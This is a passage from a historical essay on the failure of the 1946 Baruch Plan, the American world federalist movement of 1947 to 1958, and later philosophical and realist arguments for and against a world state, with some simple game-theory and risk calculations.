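The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), it would eliminate the stock once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Before that, the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe count this survey among Baruch's changes and call it a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where Soviet uranium lay and then abandon the process without losing much. The criticism of this sequence is fair, but the sequence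 did not originate with Baruch. Barnard and colleagues had also insisted that the Authority's first major task be to survey and control raw materials, and had set no date for giving up the bombs.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed nearly the reverse order. States would first sign a ban on making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months after it took effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of scientific information and see that states observed the ban.

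| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch Plan | Gromyko proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous activities** | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them but may not make weapons |
| **Punishment** | Left open | Set penalties, with no veto | National laws; the Council's veto stays |
| **American bombs** | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once control is working | Destroyed within three months |

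In July, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report reprinted by Papers Past, Gromyko repeated that nations would punish violators within their own borders. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. His objection was sound, because Gromyko's proposal would have required a government that built a bomb to prosecute itself.

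Baruch's proposal to abolish the veto made less difference than either side pretended. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war, and no Council vote could stop them or take the place of war. Abolishing the veto would have made punishment lawful but no easier to carry out. The proposal also gave the Soviet government, which expected to be outvoted, a respectable reason to refuse. Time reported that delegates who had warmly applauded Baruch's speech privately called the veto clause unrealistic.

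### From the vote to the deadlock

By August the talks had stalled. At France's suggestion, the delegates asked their scientific and technical committee whether effective control was possible. The scientists could agree on how uranium behaves, and their work went better than the political debate.

In October the Soviet position appeared to soften. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, then suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies within the Security Council's system, and Stalin approved on 9 November. The historian David Holloway describes these cables from Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Molotov also accepted that the inspectors' daily work would not be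 subject to a veto.

Baruch wanted a decision before the end of the year, and the Commission voted on 30 December 1946. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported ten votes in favour, none against and two abstentions. Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands and the United States voted in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote took place in the Commission, not in the Security Council as Zaidi and Dafoe state, so the abstentions could not block the report. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

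Gromyko showed in a speech on 5 March 1947 that the dispute went beyond punishment without a veto, which Kihss had thought was the only major point left. According to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he demanded that the United States destroy its bombs before anyone signed a control treaty. He also said that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. Giving way on the veto would not have met this objection, because it was to the Authority itself.

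The Council asked the Commission for a second report, and by 1948 it had received a third. An Energy Department history published by OSTI, the department's office of scientific information, calls the Baruch Plan a dead letter by early 1947 and the later debate a token one. In mid-1947 Oppenheimer asked Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to withdraw from the talks because he no longer believed negotiation with the Soviet government was possible. When the Western powers discussed giving each country a quota of atomic production, Soviet delegates received instructions in November 1948 that quotas were useless unless atomic weapons were banned first. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* lists the directive among its Soviet documents.

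### Why it failed

The archives best support the view that Stalin meant to have a bomb whatever the Commission offered. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so neither the veto clause nor Baruch's manner can have caused it. Holloway reads the cables of late 1946 as evidence that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but not that they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative served that purpose. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

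Gromyko also recalled that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. American records largely support Stalin's view. As its conventional forces rapidly demobilised, the US government relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe, and many officials also hoped it would help them in diplomacy. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost any hope it had for international control and continued the talks for propaganda. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions.

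Even two sincere governments would have had trouble with the order of the steps. Wallace compared the Soviet Union to a card player with only two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

The first payoff table shows how much trust this required. Suppose A opens its territory and gives up its programme first, and B gives up its bombs afterwards with probability *c*. A receives 30 if B keeps its promise, 0 if B does not, and 10 if it refuses the deal and both stay armed. A should accept only if 30*c* is more than 10, or *c* is above one third. But if a broken promise leaves B with a map of A's plants and the bombers to destroy them, the outcome for A may be closer to −50. Now A needs

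30*c* − 50(1 − *c*) > 10

and *c* has to exceed 75 percent. B still does better by keeping its bombs, so A has little reason to expect that B will follow. Baruch's order put the Soviet Union in A's position, and Gromyko's put the United States there.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have revealed enough to reassure the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and inspectors could have found targets for a preventive attack. His approval of inspection bodies in November 1946 is some evidence that he might have admitted inspectors. But he accepted these bodies only on paper, within the Security Council, where he kept his veto, and nobody tested the offer.

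Secrecy mattered mainly because it made Americans overconfident. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His estimate rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few of the people he advised could question it. Officials who expected the American monopoly to last twenty years had much less reason to bargain it away than if they had expected the four years it actually lasted. Espionage helped the Soviet programme directly. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 also turned many Americans against sharing anything, but historians disagree about how far the exposure changed US policy towards Moscow.

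Loss of public interest is the weakest explanation for the plan's failure. American support for international control did fall after the spy scandal, and the scientists spent much of 1946 lobbying over who would run atomic energy at home. But the government still proposed international control after the scandal, first in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan and then in Baruch's offer. More public pressure might have won a better offer from Washington, but Stalin did not answer to American voters, and there is little sign that he would have accepted it.

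Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. That seems right, though they warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. The changes they think might have saved it are drastic, such as equal military strength on both sides, or Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 and a successor more willing to accommodate the United States. By 1949 the American stockpile had grown in two years from fewer than 20 bombs to more than 100, and the Soviet Union had tested a bomb of its own.

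## 1947 to 1958: the world federalist movement in politics

While the atomic talks were failing at the United Nations, Americans who wanted a world government organised a political lobby. In February 1947 five groups met at Asheville, North Carolina, and merged to form the United World Federalists, whose official name continued "For World Government With Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War". They wanted a federation that would control armies and major weapons but leave each country its own economy and customs. Their first president, Cord Meyer, was a 26-year-old former Marine who had lost an eye on Guam and had attended the San Francisco conference as an aide to an American delegate.

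### From 18,000 members to 45,000

Yoder, in *The United World Federalists*, puts the combined membership of the five groups at about 18,000. By 1949 the organisation had 720 local chapters and 45,000 members, who paid three dollars a year. That June, 8,000 people came to a rally at Madison Square Garden, where Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas was the main speaker. These are large numbers for a cause that offered its members so little personally, but 45,000 was only about 3 in every 10,000 Americans. The movement's influence depended on the much larger number of people who told pollsters and legislators that they agreed with it.

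In his book *Peace or Anarchy*, Meyer repeated the atomic scientists' argument for world government and added that only a federation could restrain countries as different as the United States and the Soviet Union. He blamed both governments for the growing hostility between them. Members of his organization often compared their task to drafting the American constitution in 1787.

Federalists in other countries were organising too. In August 1947 more than 400 people from over 20 countries met at Montreux in Switzerland, according to Democracy Without Borders' *The Montreux Declaration for federal world government revisited* (2022). The World Federalist Movement's *Montreux Declaration* (1947) sets out six principles for a world federation. It would be open to every nation, take over the powers that concern world affairs, and enforce its laws directly on individuals. It would have its own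 armed forces, while members kept only enough weapons for internal policing. It would also own atomic development and raise its own taxes.

The delegates proposed to pursue this goal by two routes at once. They would press governments to amend the UN Charter, and they would call a world constituent assembly by 1950 to write a constitution and submit it to governments, parliaments and peoples. The first route needed Stalin's consent because the Soviet Union could veto amendments to the Charter. The second seemed to avoid this problem, but governments would still have to hand over their armies under a constitution written by private citizens. No assembly produced such a constitution by the deadline.

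### What the polls asked

The federalists could point to several polls in which most Americans seemed to agree with them. In August 1946 Gallup asked whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control every country's armed forces, including those of the United States. The National Opinion Research Center's *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries* (1947) gives the result as 54 percent in favour, 24 percent against and 22 percent undecided. That same month the pollster Elmo Roper asked whether people would want the United States to give up its army and navy and contribute men to an international police force if every other country did the same. In his poll, 52 percent were willing and 33 percent were not. Yoder reports a single poll with 52 percent for, 24 against and 22 undecided, which appears to combine Roper's first figure with Gallup's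 other two.

Roper got an even higher figure, 62 percent, when he asked about an elected world congress whose decisions on all problems between countries would bind every country. Two Harvard academics disagreed about this result in The Harvard Crimson's *Finer and Sohn Disagree on Poll On World Order*. Herman Finer, a visiting lecturer in government, thought it insignificant because Roper had not explained how many seats each country would have or what counted as a problem between countries. Louis Sohn, a research fellow in international law, thought it showed that the public was far ahead of Congress.

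Finer was right that the question was vague, but a more serious weakness was that Roper asked people to suppose every other country had already agreed. In the terms of the earlier payoff tables, he asked what A should do once B has disarmed, and a majority chose to disarm as well. This is some evidence that many Americans saw the arms race as a Stag Hunt, but we can't infer from it how many would have risked disarming while the Soviet Union was still undecided.

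Support also fell when pollsters mentioned a drawback or an alternative. In the spring of 1946, the National Opinion Research Center found 70 percent in favour of a UN law against making atomic weapons. The figure fell to 56 percent if the United States would have to destroy its own bombs. Only 39 percent would accept international inspection if it let other countries learn how America made atomic weapons. *Fortune* magazine's survey of March 1947 offered a choice between separate alliances, the existing United Nations and starting plans for a world government, and 17 percent chose the last. The gap between this and Gallup's 54 percent is probably due mostly to the wording, since Gallup had presented world government as a way to strengthen the United Nations and *Fortune* presented it as an alternative.

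Many of the same people wanted a stronger national army. Asked to choose in November 1945, 57 percent preferred a law requiring military training for American boys, and 36 percent preferred first trying to get the world organisation to abolish such training everywhere. In April 1948 Meyer could still cite a Roper poll in which 63 percent favoured an American initiative to turn the United Nations into a strong federation, though few of the people who agreed had been asked to give anything up.

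### Resolutions in the states

The federalists also worked through the state legislatures. In 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, the North Carolina lawyer Robert Lee Humber persuaded his own state to adopt a declaration in favour of a "Federation of the World". He then lobbied nearly every other legislature himself. Sixteen adopted his resolution and others accepted a modified form, according to NCpedia's *Humber, Robert Lee*. These resolutions did not bind Congress. One of them, the Maryland General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution 4*, asked Congress to approve the principle of world federation and the president to start the process of writing a constitution for it.

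A formal call for a constitutional convention was a much more serious step, because Article V of the US Constitution requires Congress to call a convention to propose amendments if two thirds of the state legislatures apply for one. The Maine Legislature's *Joint Resolution Proposing a Constitutional Convention of the United States* (1949), as introduced by a member from Portland, called for a convention limited to amendments about a world constitution. The amendments would let the United States negotiate one, subject to later ratification, or ratify one that the United Nations or a world convention had already drafted.

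Six states made such calls: California, Connecticut, Florida, Maine, New Jersey and North Carolina. The federalists needed 32 of the 48 states, and 36 would then have had to ratify any amendment. Even 32 applications might not have produced a convention, because Congress had no rules for deciding whether old applications lapsed, and probably no court would have forced it to act. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *State Applications Asking Congress to Call a Federal Constitutional Convention* (1961) lists more than 200 applications on various subjects since 1789, none of which had led to a convention. The calls are better evidence of political support than Humber's resolutions, but they did not come close to changing the Constitution.

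Voters in a few places had a direct say on world federation. In the autumn of 1948, according to Yoder, Connecticut voters approved the federalists' position by 130,548 to 11,467, or 92 percent. An earlier referendum in Massachusetts had produced a majority of about nine to one. About 880,000 people in Connecticut voted for president on the same day, so only about one in six of them voted on world federation. The rest either skipped the question or did not have it on their ballots. If the people who answered were unusually keen on the idea, the result overstates support in the state as a whole.

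In 1946, 53 of the 65 candidates for Congress who answered a questionnaire favoured turning the United Nations into a federation that could legislate by majority vote. But several hundred people were running, and those who disliked the idea had less reason to reply.

### House Concurrent Resolution 64

The movement's best chance in Washington came in 1949, with a resolution to make it a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy to strengthen the United Nations and seek to develop it into a world federation. The federation would be open to all nations and have limited powers, adequate to keep the peace by making, interpreting and enforcing world law. Pointer (2019), an officer of a present-day federalist group, reproduces the resolution in full.

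House Concurrent Resolution 64 had 111 co-sponsors, about a quarter of the House, and a matching Senate resolution had 21. They came from both parties and included two future presidents, John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. A concurrent resolution expresses the opinion of Congress and does not have the force of law. This one set no date and did not mention the veto, the distribution of votes or what to do if the Soviet Union refused. Members could support it without accepting any particular plan, which helps explain why so many sponsored it and why many of them dropped the subject so easily.

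The House Committee on Foreign Affairs held its hearings on 12 and 13 October 1949, less than three weeks after Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test (*To seek development of the United Nations into a world federation*, 1950). By the time a Senate subcommittee sat for nine days in February 1950, the federalists had competitors. The subcommittee had at least eight resolutions before it, according to *Congress and Proposals for International Government* (1950). One proposed exploring a federal union of the North Atlantic democracies, an idea the journalist Clarence Streit had promoted since 1939. Streit's supporters thought only like-minded peoples could share a government. Alan Cranston, Meyer's successor as president of the United World Federalists, replied that people set up governments because they have to live together and find it hard to do so peacefully.

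The banker James Warburg made the federalists' best-known statement. He told senators that world government would come anyway, and that the only question was whether it would come "by consent or by conquest", according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Revision of the United Nations Charter* (1950). In the same testimony he admitted that passing the resolution would not overcome Soviet resistance, though he thought it would still give American policy a positive aim and unite most of the world outside the Soviet bloc behind it. This is a reasonable case for a declaration, but in making it Warburg also conceded that the declaration might produce a stronger anti-Soviet coalition without producing a world government. Neither chamber adopted the resolution.

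### How the movement lost its following

The Soviet atomic test confirmed the federalists' prediction that the American monopoly would be short, which in theory should have helped them. But it weakened their bargaining position, because the United States could no longer offer to give up a weapon that only it had. Many Americans also took the test as a reason to build more bombs.

The Korean War did more obvious damage. In June 1950 North Korea, which the Soviet Union had armed, invaded the South, and American soldiers were soon fighting there under the UN flag. The federalists could point out that the Security Council had managed to organise a defence only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. But much of the public concluded that communist governments had to be resisted, and the idea of sharing an army with them sounded absurd. In 1946 Truman had told Congress that the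 United Nations should develop into the representative of the world as one society. In August 1950 the State Department printed a speech in which one of its officials told the United World Federalists that the Soviet Union had never had the slightest intention of joining an acceptable federation.

Opponents attacked the federalists as subversives. At the Senate hearings of February 1950, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and several patriotic women's societies accused them of disloyalty. The Harvard Crimson reported in *World Federalists Support State Bill* that a Marine veterans' group called the sponsors traitors when Meyer spoke in Massachusetts for a constitutional amendment the following month. The writer Joseph Kamp listed members of Congress who had supported federalist proposals in a published book. In 1952 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding for organisations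 that promoted world government or world citizenship. The accusation of communism was odd because Moscow also attacked the movement. According to Meyer, Soviet radio had called him the fig leaf of American imperialism.

State legislatures began to withdraw their resolutions. Virginia's senators decided that world government would mean surrendering national sovereignty. North Carolina withdrew a convention application in 1951 because of changed world conditions, according to a document in the Reagan Library. Other states left theirs in place for decades. Connecticut's House of Representatives did not vote to rescind its 1949 call until at least 2019, when Matt Blumenthal, who presented the resolution, took his seat. The vote was 145 to 0, and Hartford Business Journal's *State House unanimously agrees* quotes a Republican member who said he had been embarrassed to learn that the call existed.

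Membership had fallen only slightly by 1951, to about 40,000. By 1956 it was about 17,000, and annual income had dropped from over $180,000 to about $65,000. Most of the loss therefore came at least a year after the Korean War began. This suggests that the Soviet test and the invasion did not immediately drive committed members away, although they may well have stopped new ones from joining.

Yoder argues that the leaders also ruined their own case. They had at first treated nationalism, including American nationalism, as the main cause of war, but when they were attacked they tried to prove how American they were. Cranston said that the organisation barred communists from membership. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who became its president in 1952, defended himself at a public meeting by recalling that he had once given an anti-communist speech at the State Department's request. In 1950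 the members reaffirmed that a federation must be open to everyone, but a year later they agreed to accept a partial one if the Soviet Union stayed out. Their 1956 platform included "Halting Communist Expansion". Meyer joined the Central Intelligence Agency in 1951.

The largest fall in membership followed the change of policy, which fits Yoder's argument. Cousins later agreed that the movement had been strongest when its message was purest. But the attacks and the war came first, and they would probably have driven many members away whatever the federalists said. A purer message would not have changed Stalin's mind either. Andreas Bummel's organisation, Democracy Without Borders, now says it was a delusion to believe in 1947 that a world federation could include Stalin's government. The federalists could exclude the Soviet Union and become another anti-Soviet alliance, or insist on including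 it and have no plausible way to begin. Yoder's account of how they handled this dilemma is persuasive, but the claim that courage would have got them out of it is not.

### Two constitutions for the world

The congressional resolution did not specify how a federation would work. The most ambitious proposal came from a University of Chicago committee led by the university's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, which began work in late 1945. Its secretary was the Italian-born writer Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, and its members included the philosopher Mortimer Adler and Rexford Tugwell, a former adviser to Franklin Roosevelt. The committee published its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* in 1948. In 1958 Sohn, by then a Harvard law professor, and Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer who had helped found the United World Federalists, published *World Peace Through World Law*, which rewrote the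 UN Charter article by article.

| | Chicago draft, 1948 | Clark and Sohn, 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| **Powers** | War and weapons, taxes, a world bank, trade, migration and border changes | Disarmament and the prevention of war, with limited taxes and some development aid |
| **Voting** | One delegate per million people; the delegates elect a council of 99 | Between 1 and 30 seats per country in the Assembly; an executive council of 17 with no veto |
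| **Enforcement** | Federal courts, and armed forces under the president and six elected guardians | UN courts for individuals, sanctions against states, and a standing force of 200,000 to 600,000 |

The Chicago committee thought peace would not last without justice, so its draft gave the federation power over much of economic life and declared earth, water, air and energy to be the common property of the human race. Clark and Sohn wanted to ask governments for only what was needed to prevent war, and they capped the organisation's revenue at 2 percent of world output. Their plan was nearer to what the United World Federalists had campaigned for, but it still required every country to give up all its armed forces except police.

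Allocating votes was difficult in both plans, since one vote per country would let tiny states outvote most of mankind and one vote per person would give China and India enormous power. The Chicago committee grouped the delegates into nine regions. Each region would have nine of the council's 99 seats, and the delegates would fill the other 18 with people from any region. The regions built around the United States and the Soviet Union would each be sure of only nine seats.

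Clark and Sohn allotted seats on a scale that rose with population but stopped at 30. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would have 30 seats each, while Iceland would have one. China had about 650 million people and Iceland had 170,000, so an Icelander's vote would weigh well over a hundred times as much as a Chinese citizen's. That is hard to defend as democracy, but it may have been a necessary compromise. Both superpowers had insisted on a veto in 1945, but neither could have blocked a decision alone under either plan.

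Clark and Sohn also worked out how states would disarm. After a census of weapons, every country would cut its forces by a tenth each year for ten years while the world force grew, and UN inspectors would check each stage. Making both changes gradually reduces the problem of who moves first, which had troubled Baruch and Gromyko.

The last stage of disarmament is the most dangerous. A few hidden bombs give a state a far greater advantage in a disarmed world than in an armed one, so by the earlier formula inspectors would need a much higher chance of finding them. The United States had about 7,000 nuclear warheads in 1958. Hiding 1 percent of them would have left it with about 70, several times its entire stockpile in early 1947. Clark and Sohn proposed letting the world force draw on a reserve of nuclear weapons if a state used them or was about to do so. This might deter cheating, but it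 would also require governments to trust the world authority with the weapons they had just given up.

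## 1945 to 2019: objections to a world state and its return in academic theory

By the time Clark and Sohn published their plan, critics had spent more than a decade asking whether a world authority could hold together and what would stop it from becoming a tyranny.

### Does a government need a community first?

Niebuhr attacked the American movement's favourite comparison, the founding of the United States. In "The Myth of World Government", an article for *The Nation* in March 1946, he denied that people can create a community by agreeing to a contract. *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, by Lovin, quotes him as saying that human communities had "a long history of organic cohesion" before they consciously tried to change or extend it. The Americans of 1787 mostly shared a language and a legal tradition and had just fought a war together. Niebuhr saw nothing like this in the world in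 1946, and he noticed that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian.

Niebuhr also thought that a world government founded too early would be dangerous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he feared that without a social and cultural basis for unity, it would have to rule by authoritarian means. Oppenheimer had a similar worry about joining societies with different values, but Niebuhr's applies even if every government signs willingly.

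Some of his contemporaries thought he had the order wrong. The American churchman Richard Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, treated world government and world community as aims that churches should pursue together. The philosopher Susanne Langer, in *World Law and World Reform*, argued that the world already had the conflicts of a single society and lacked only the law. Business had already outgrown national borders, she pointed out. Companies competed for raw materials and markets all over the world with no court to settle their disputes, so governments pressed their citizens' claims against each other.

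Italy's history gives Niebuhr's critics some support. When the country unified in 1861, perhaps one person in ten spoke Italian, and the new state spent generations turning its subjects into Italians through schools and military service. So a government can create much of the community it needs, which weakens Niebuhr's claim that community must come first. But unification also took several wars, and the new government sent a large army to put down resistance in the south. Those conflicts support his fear of what happens when a government is formed before a community exists.

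Federalists could also reply that a government with power only over weapons needs less loyalty than one that sets taxes and school lessons. That is true of its daily business, but it would need a great deal of loyalty in a crisis, when it would have to disarm a country whose people believed they were in danger.

### What Kant meant by "soulless despotism"

Kant made an older and more famous objection in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a "soulless despotism" would destroy the seed of good and then decay into anarchy. By despotism he meant a government in which the ruler carries out laws he has made himself, so that his private will replaces public law. A democracy could be despotic in this sense, so world elections alone would not answer his objection.

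Scholars disagree about what Kant was rejecting. Pauline Kleingeld argues that he opposed only a world state created by violence, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. If they are right, Kant's warning does not apply to a federation that states join by choice. In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), Bo Fang argues that the warning does apply. Fang notes that Kant thought most states began in violence and that some improved later, so a violent origin cannot be what makes a state despotic.

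Kant's wording in 1795 supports Kleingeld, since he describes one power that outgrows and absorbs the rest. But a 1793 essay supports Fang, because in it Kant imagines states accepting a common constitution under the pressure of constant war, without one conquering the others. He warns that this might lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened before in states that grew too large.

Fang finds two reasons in Kant for expecting a world state to be worse than an ordinary one. In Kant's view, the main check on a ruler is a public that follows politics and criticises it openly. People do this partly out of self-interest, and they stop paying attention when decisions are remote and abstract. The other check is foreign competition. The danger of war forces a ruler to leave his subjects some freedom, because a strong country needs wealth and wealth requires some freedom. A world ruler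 would not face this pressure.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney draws the opposite conclusion from the absence of foreign enemies. He argues that governments have always used outside threats to justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent, and that a world government would have no such threats to cite. Campbell Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, considers this the central reason to think that a world government could stay small and federal. He adds that Kant was weighing despotism against eighteenth-century wars, which could not have wiped out humanity.

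The evidence that competition between states protects freedom is mixed. The Soviet Union terrorised its people in the 1930s and still built the industry that helped defeat Germany, so foreign danger does not guarantee freedom. Fifty years later, its failure to keep up with freer countries helped bring it down. Deudney's argument is also incomplete, because a ruler without foreign enemies can still denounce separatists and saboteurs at home. The liberal philosopher John Rawls followed Kant and expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

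### The way there, and who would be in charge

Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted that a federation could keep the peace but worried about how anyone would create it. He was commenting on the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's 1713 plan, under which Europe's princes would submit disputes to a permanent congress and jointly attack any member that defied it. Rousseau thought the plan so rational that if it existed for a single day it would last forever. But he expected the princes to refuse, which left revolution as the only means. He suspected that a revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

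The usual reply is that states can merge slowly and by consent. In 1938 it would have sounded absurd to predict that France and Germany would soon share a parliament and a market. But the European Union is a weak precedent for states giving up control of their weapons, because its members kept their armies.

How much danger is worth accepting on the way depends on the alternatives. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, which adds up to 63 percent over a century. Suppose that founding a world state carries a one-time risk of war of 10 percent and then reduces the yearly risk to 0.1 percent. The total over the century is

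1 − 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19 percent

That is a large improvement. But if separate states could cut the yearly risk to 0.2 percent through arms control and better communication, their total risk would be about 18 percent, and they would have no reason to attempt the transition.

Another suspicion is that "world government" would be a polite name for the rule of one country. The British scholar Martin Wight observed that cosmopolitan ideals usually turn into tyranny and imperialism in practice, and the American writer James Burnham thought that a world state could arise only by conquest. Stalin viewed the Baruch Plan similarly. Some American writers have openly defended this outcome, arguing that American leadership would be easier to establish than a true world state, and better. The war in Iraq badly damaged that argument, since American power provoked resistance even in one middle-sized country.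 Federalists such as the Chicago committee and Clark and Sohn answered the suspicion on paper with voting rules that let no country decide alone, but it is harder to prevent the richest members from supplying most of the officials, soldiers and equipment.

### Competition and exit

Most opponents of world government defend national sovereignty, but the legal scholar Ilya Somin opposes world government because he favours nearly open borders and considers nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world. He published a version of this argument in 2017 and later expanded it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

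Somin values the choice between governments. Countries that compete for investment and skilled workers have a reason to keep their policies tolerable, and they can copy each other's successes. The example of Western Europe helped end communism in the East. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters sensibly spend little time studying politics. A family that can emigrate has more reason to study its options carefully, because its decision determines which government it lives under. Under a world government nobody could emigrate, and voters who already know little about their own country would also have to judge policy for Africa and China.

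These losses would be small in a federation that controlled only weapons, because its members would still have different taxes and laws and people could still move between them. Few people can move to another country now, either. Less than 4 percent of the world's population lives outside the country of their birth, largely because states keep foreigners out. Somin admits that a world government might open borders, but he thinks it might just as well restrict movement, as many governments do inside their own territory. He also doubts that a weapons-only federation would stay so limited, since central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia all gained power over time, especially in crises.

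His worst case is a democratic world government that falls to a dictator. If the risk is 1 percent a year, he puts the chance of this within a century at 37 percent. That is actually the chance of avoiding it. The chance of dictatorship is 63 percent, so his own assumption supports a stronger warning than the one he gives. No rival could overthrow such a regime or show its subjects a better life, and it would hold the only nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation would not stop it from using one on a rebellious city. (Whether new technology could make a regime of this kind permanent is a separate question.)

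The 1 percent figure is invented, and democracies differ greatly. But advocates of world government who compound a small yearly risk of nuclear war over a century have to do the same with the risk of tyranny.

Somin instead proposes cooperation among a few major powers, each large enough to know that an agreement will collapse without it. He cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which sharply reduced the pollution that damages the ozone layer. The protocol is good evidence that states can solve some shared problems without a government above them. It is less relevant to disarmament, because secretly making banned refrigerants would not let a country coerce the others, as secretly keeping weapons could.

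### Why two realists changed their minds

Realists hold that states in an anarchy must look after their own security and should distrust grand schemes for abolishing war. Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realists of their generation, both initially opposed world government. Morgenthau warned in 1947 that a world state might be a "totalitarian monster". According to Craig, both had concluded by about 1960 that a world state was logically necessary. Other scholars doubt that Niebuhr's views changed that much, and Morgenthau's change is easier to document.

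It came with the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile. Morgenthau had briefly considered whether the United States could fight a limited nuclear war, then gave up the idea. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), traces the rest of his reasoning:

1. A general nuclear war could now destroy humanity, so no political aim could justify one.
2. Only complete disarmament would remove the danger for good.
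3. A few hidden missiles would give a cheater enormous power, so no state will disarm unless something can guarantee that all the others have done so.
4. Only a world government could give that guarantee. In 1957 Morgenthau told a Senate subcommittee that effective general disarmament was "tantamount to the establishment of a world government".

He then argued in 1960 that it would not happen. States arm because they are competing for power, so they have to settle that competition before they can disarm. The United States and the Soviet Union would have had to create something stronger than either of them while they still feared each other. He saw only two shortcuts, which were for the West to disarm alone or to conquer the Soviet Union, and he rejected both. He recommended diplomacy and limited arms control in the meantime, and spent much of the following decade opposing the Vietnam War.

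The second and third steps are open to doubt. Countries can make a danger much smaller without removing it completely, and Morgenthau himself supported measures that fell short of disarmament. His prediction about the settlement has been partly tested. He wrote in 1959 that the contest would end when one system proved better at meeting human needs, and in 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 14,000 in 2019 without a world government. But Russia and the United States kept thousands each and made no move towards a common authority, so the end of the rivalry was not enough to bring one about.

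### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

After the Cold War, climate change, terrorism and financial crises revived academic interest in authority above the state. Most scholars preferred "global governance", a looser system of treaties, agencies and networks of officials with no sovereign at the top. Alexander Wendt (2003), by contrast, argued in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that a world state would eventually form. He guessed that this would happen within 100 to 200 years, but said his argument did not depend on the date.

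Wendt defines a world state as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, and it would not need a single army or leader. His theory is teleological, meaning it explains a process partly by the end towards which it develops, as a biologist might explain the growth of an embryo.

Two forces drive the process. One is the desire for recognition, an idea Wendt takes from the German philosopher Hegel. People and groups want others to treat them as beings with rights of their own, and will sometimes die for it. A master gains little from forcing a slave to honour him, because he does not respect the slave. Unequal arrangements therefore tend to break down. The other force is military technology. Rivals under anarchy keep looking for better weapons, so war becomes a steadily more destructive way of winning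 recognition.

Wendt describes five stages, each with a defect that the next one repairs.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; anyone may conquer anyone | Equals exhaust each other, and conquered peoples revolt |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, but limited war is allowed | People still die in wars that cost more and more |
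| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend each other | Any state can still leave, rearm and attack |
| World state | A common authority that can enforce the peace | Wendt thinks it does last |

A world empire would not be the final stage. Its subjects would rebel until the rulers either lost control or recognised them as equals, and that recognition would turn the empire into a world state.

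Wendt accepts that fear of war alone would not produce a world state. Two nuclear powers that can destroy each other may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as the Cold War showed. Even if everyone would be safer under a common government, each state may refuse to disarm first. His argument therefore also depends on recognition changing what states want, until their citizens think of themselves as one group.

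That change is the least certain part of the theory. Mutual recognition can lead to a friendly separation instead of a shared identity, as when the Czechs and Slovaks, who recognised each other fully, dissolved their common state in 1993. Vaughn Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to the word "inevitable", arguing that very little apart from death lies beyond human choice. The criticism was pointed because Wendt had helped to found constructivism, the school of thought which holds that anarchy is what states make of it.

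A simple calculation shows what else inevitability would require. Suppose that in any year there is a small chance *a* that a permanent world state forms and a small chance *b* that a war destroys civilisation for good. Whichever happens first ends the process, so the chance that a world state ever forms is

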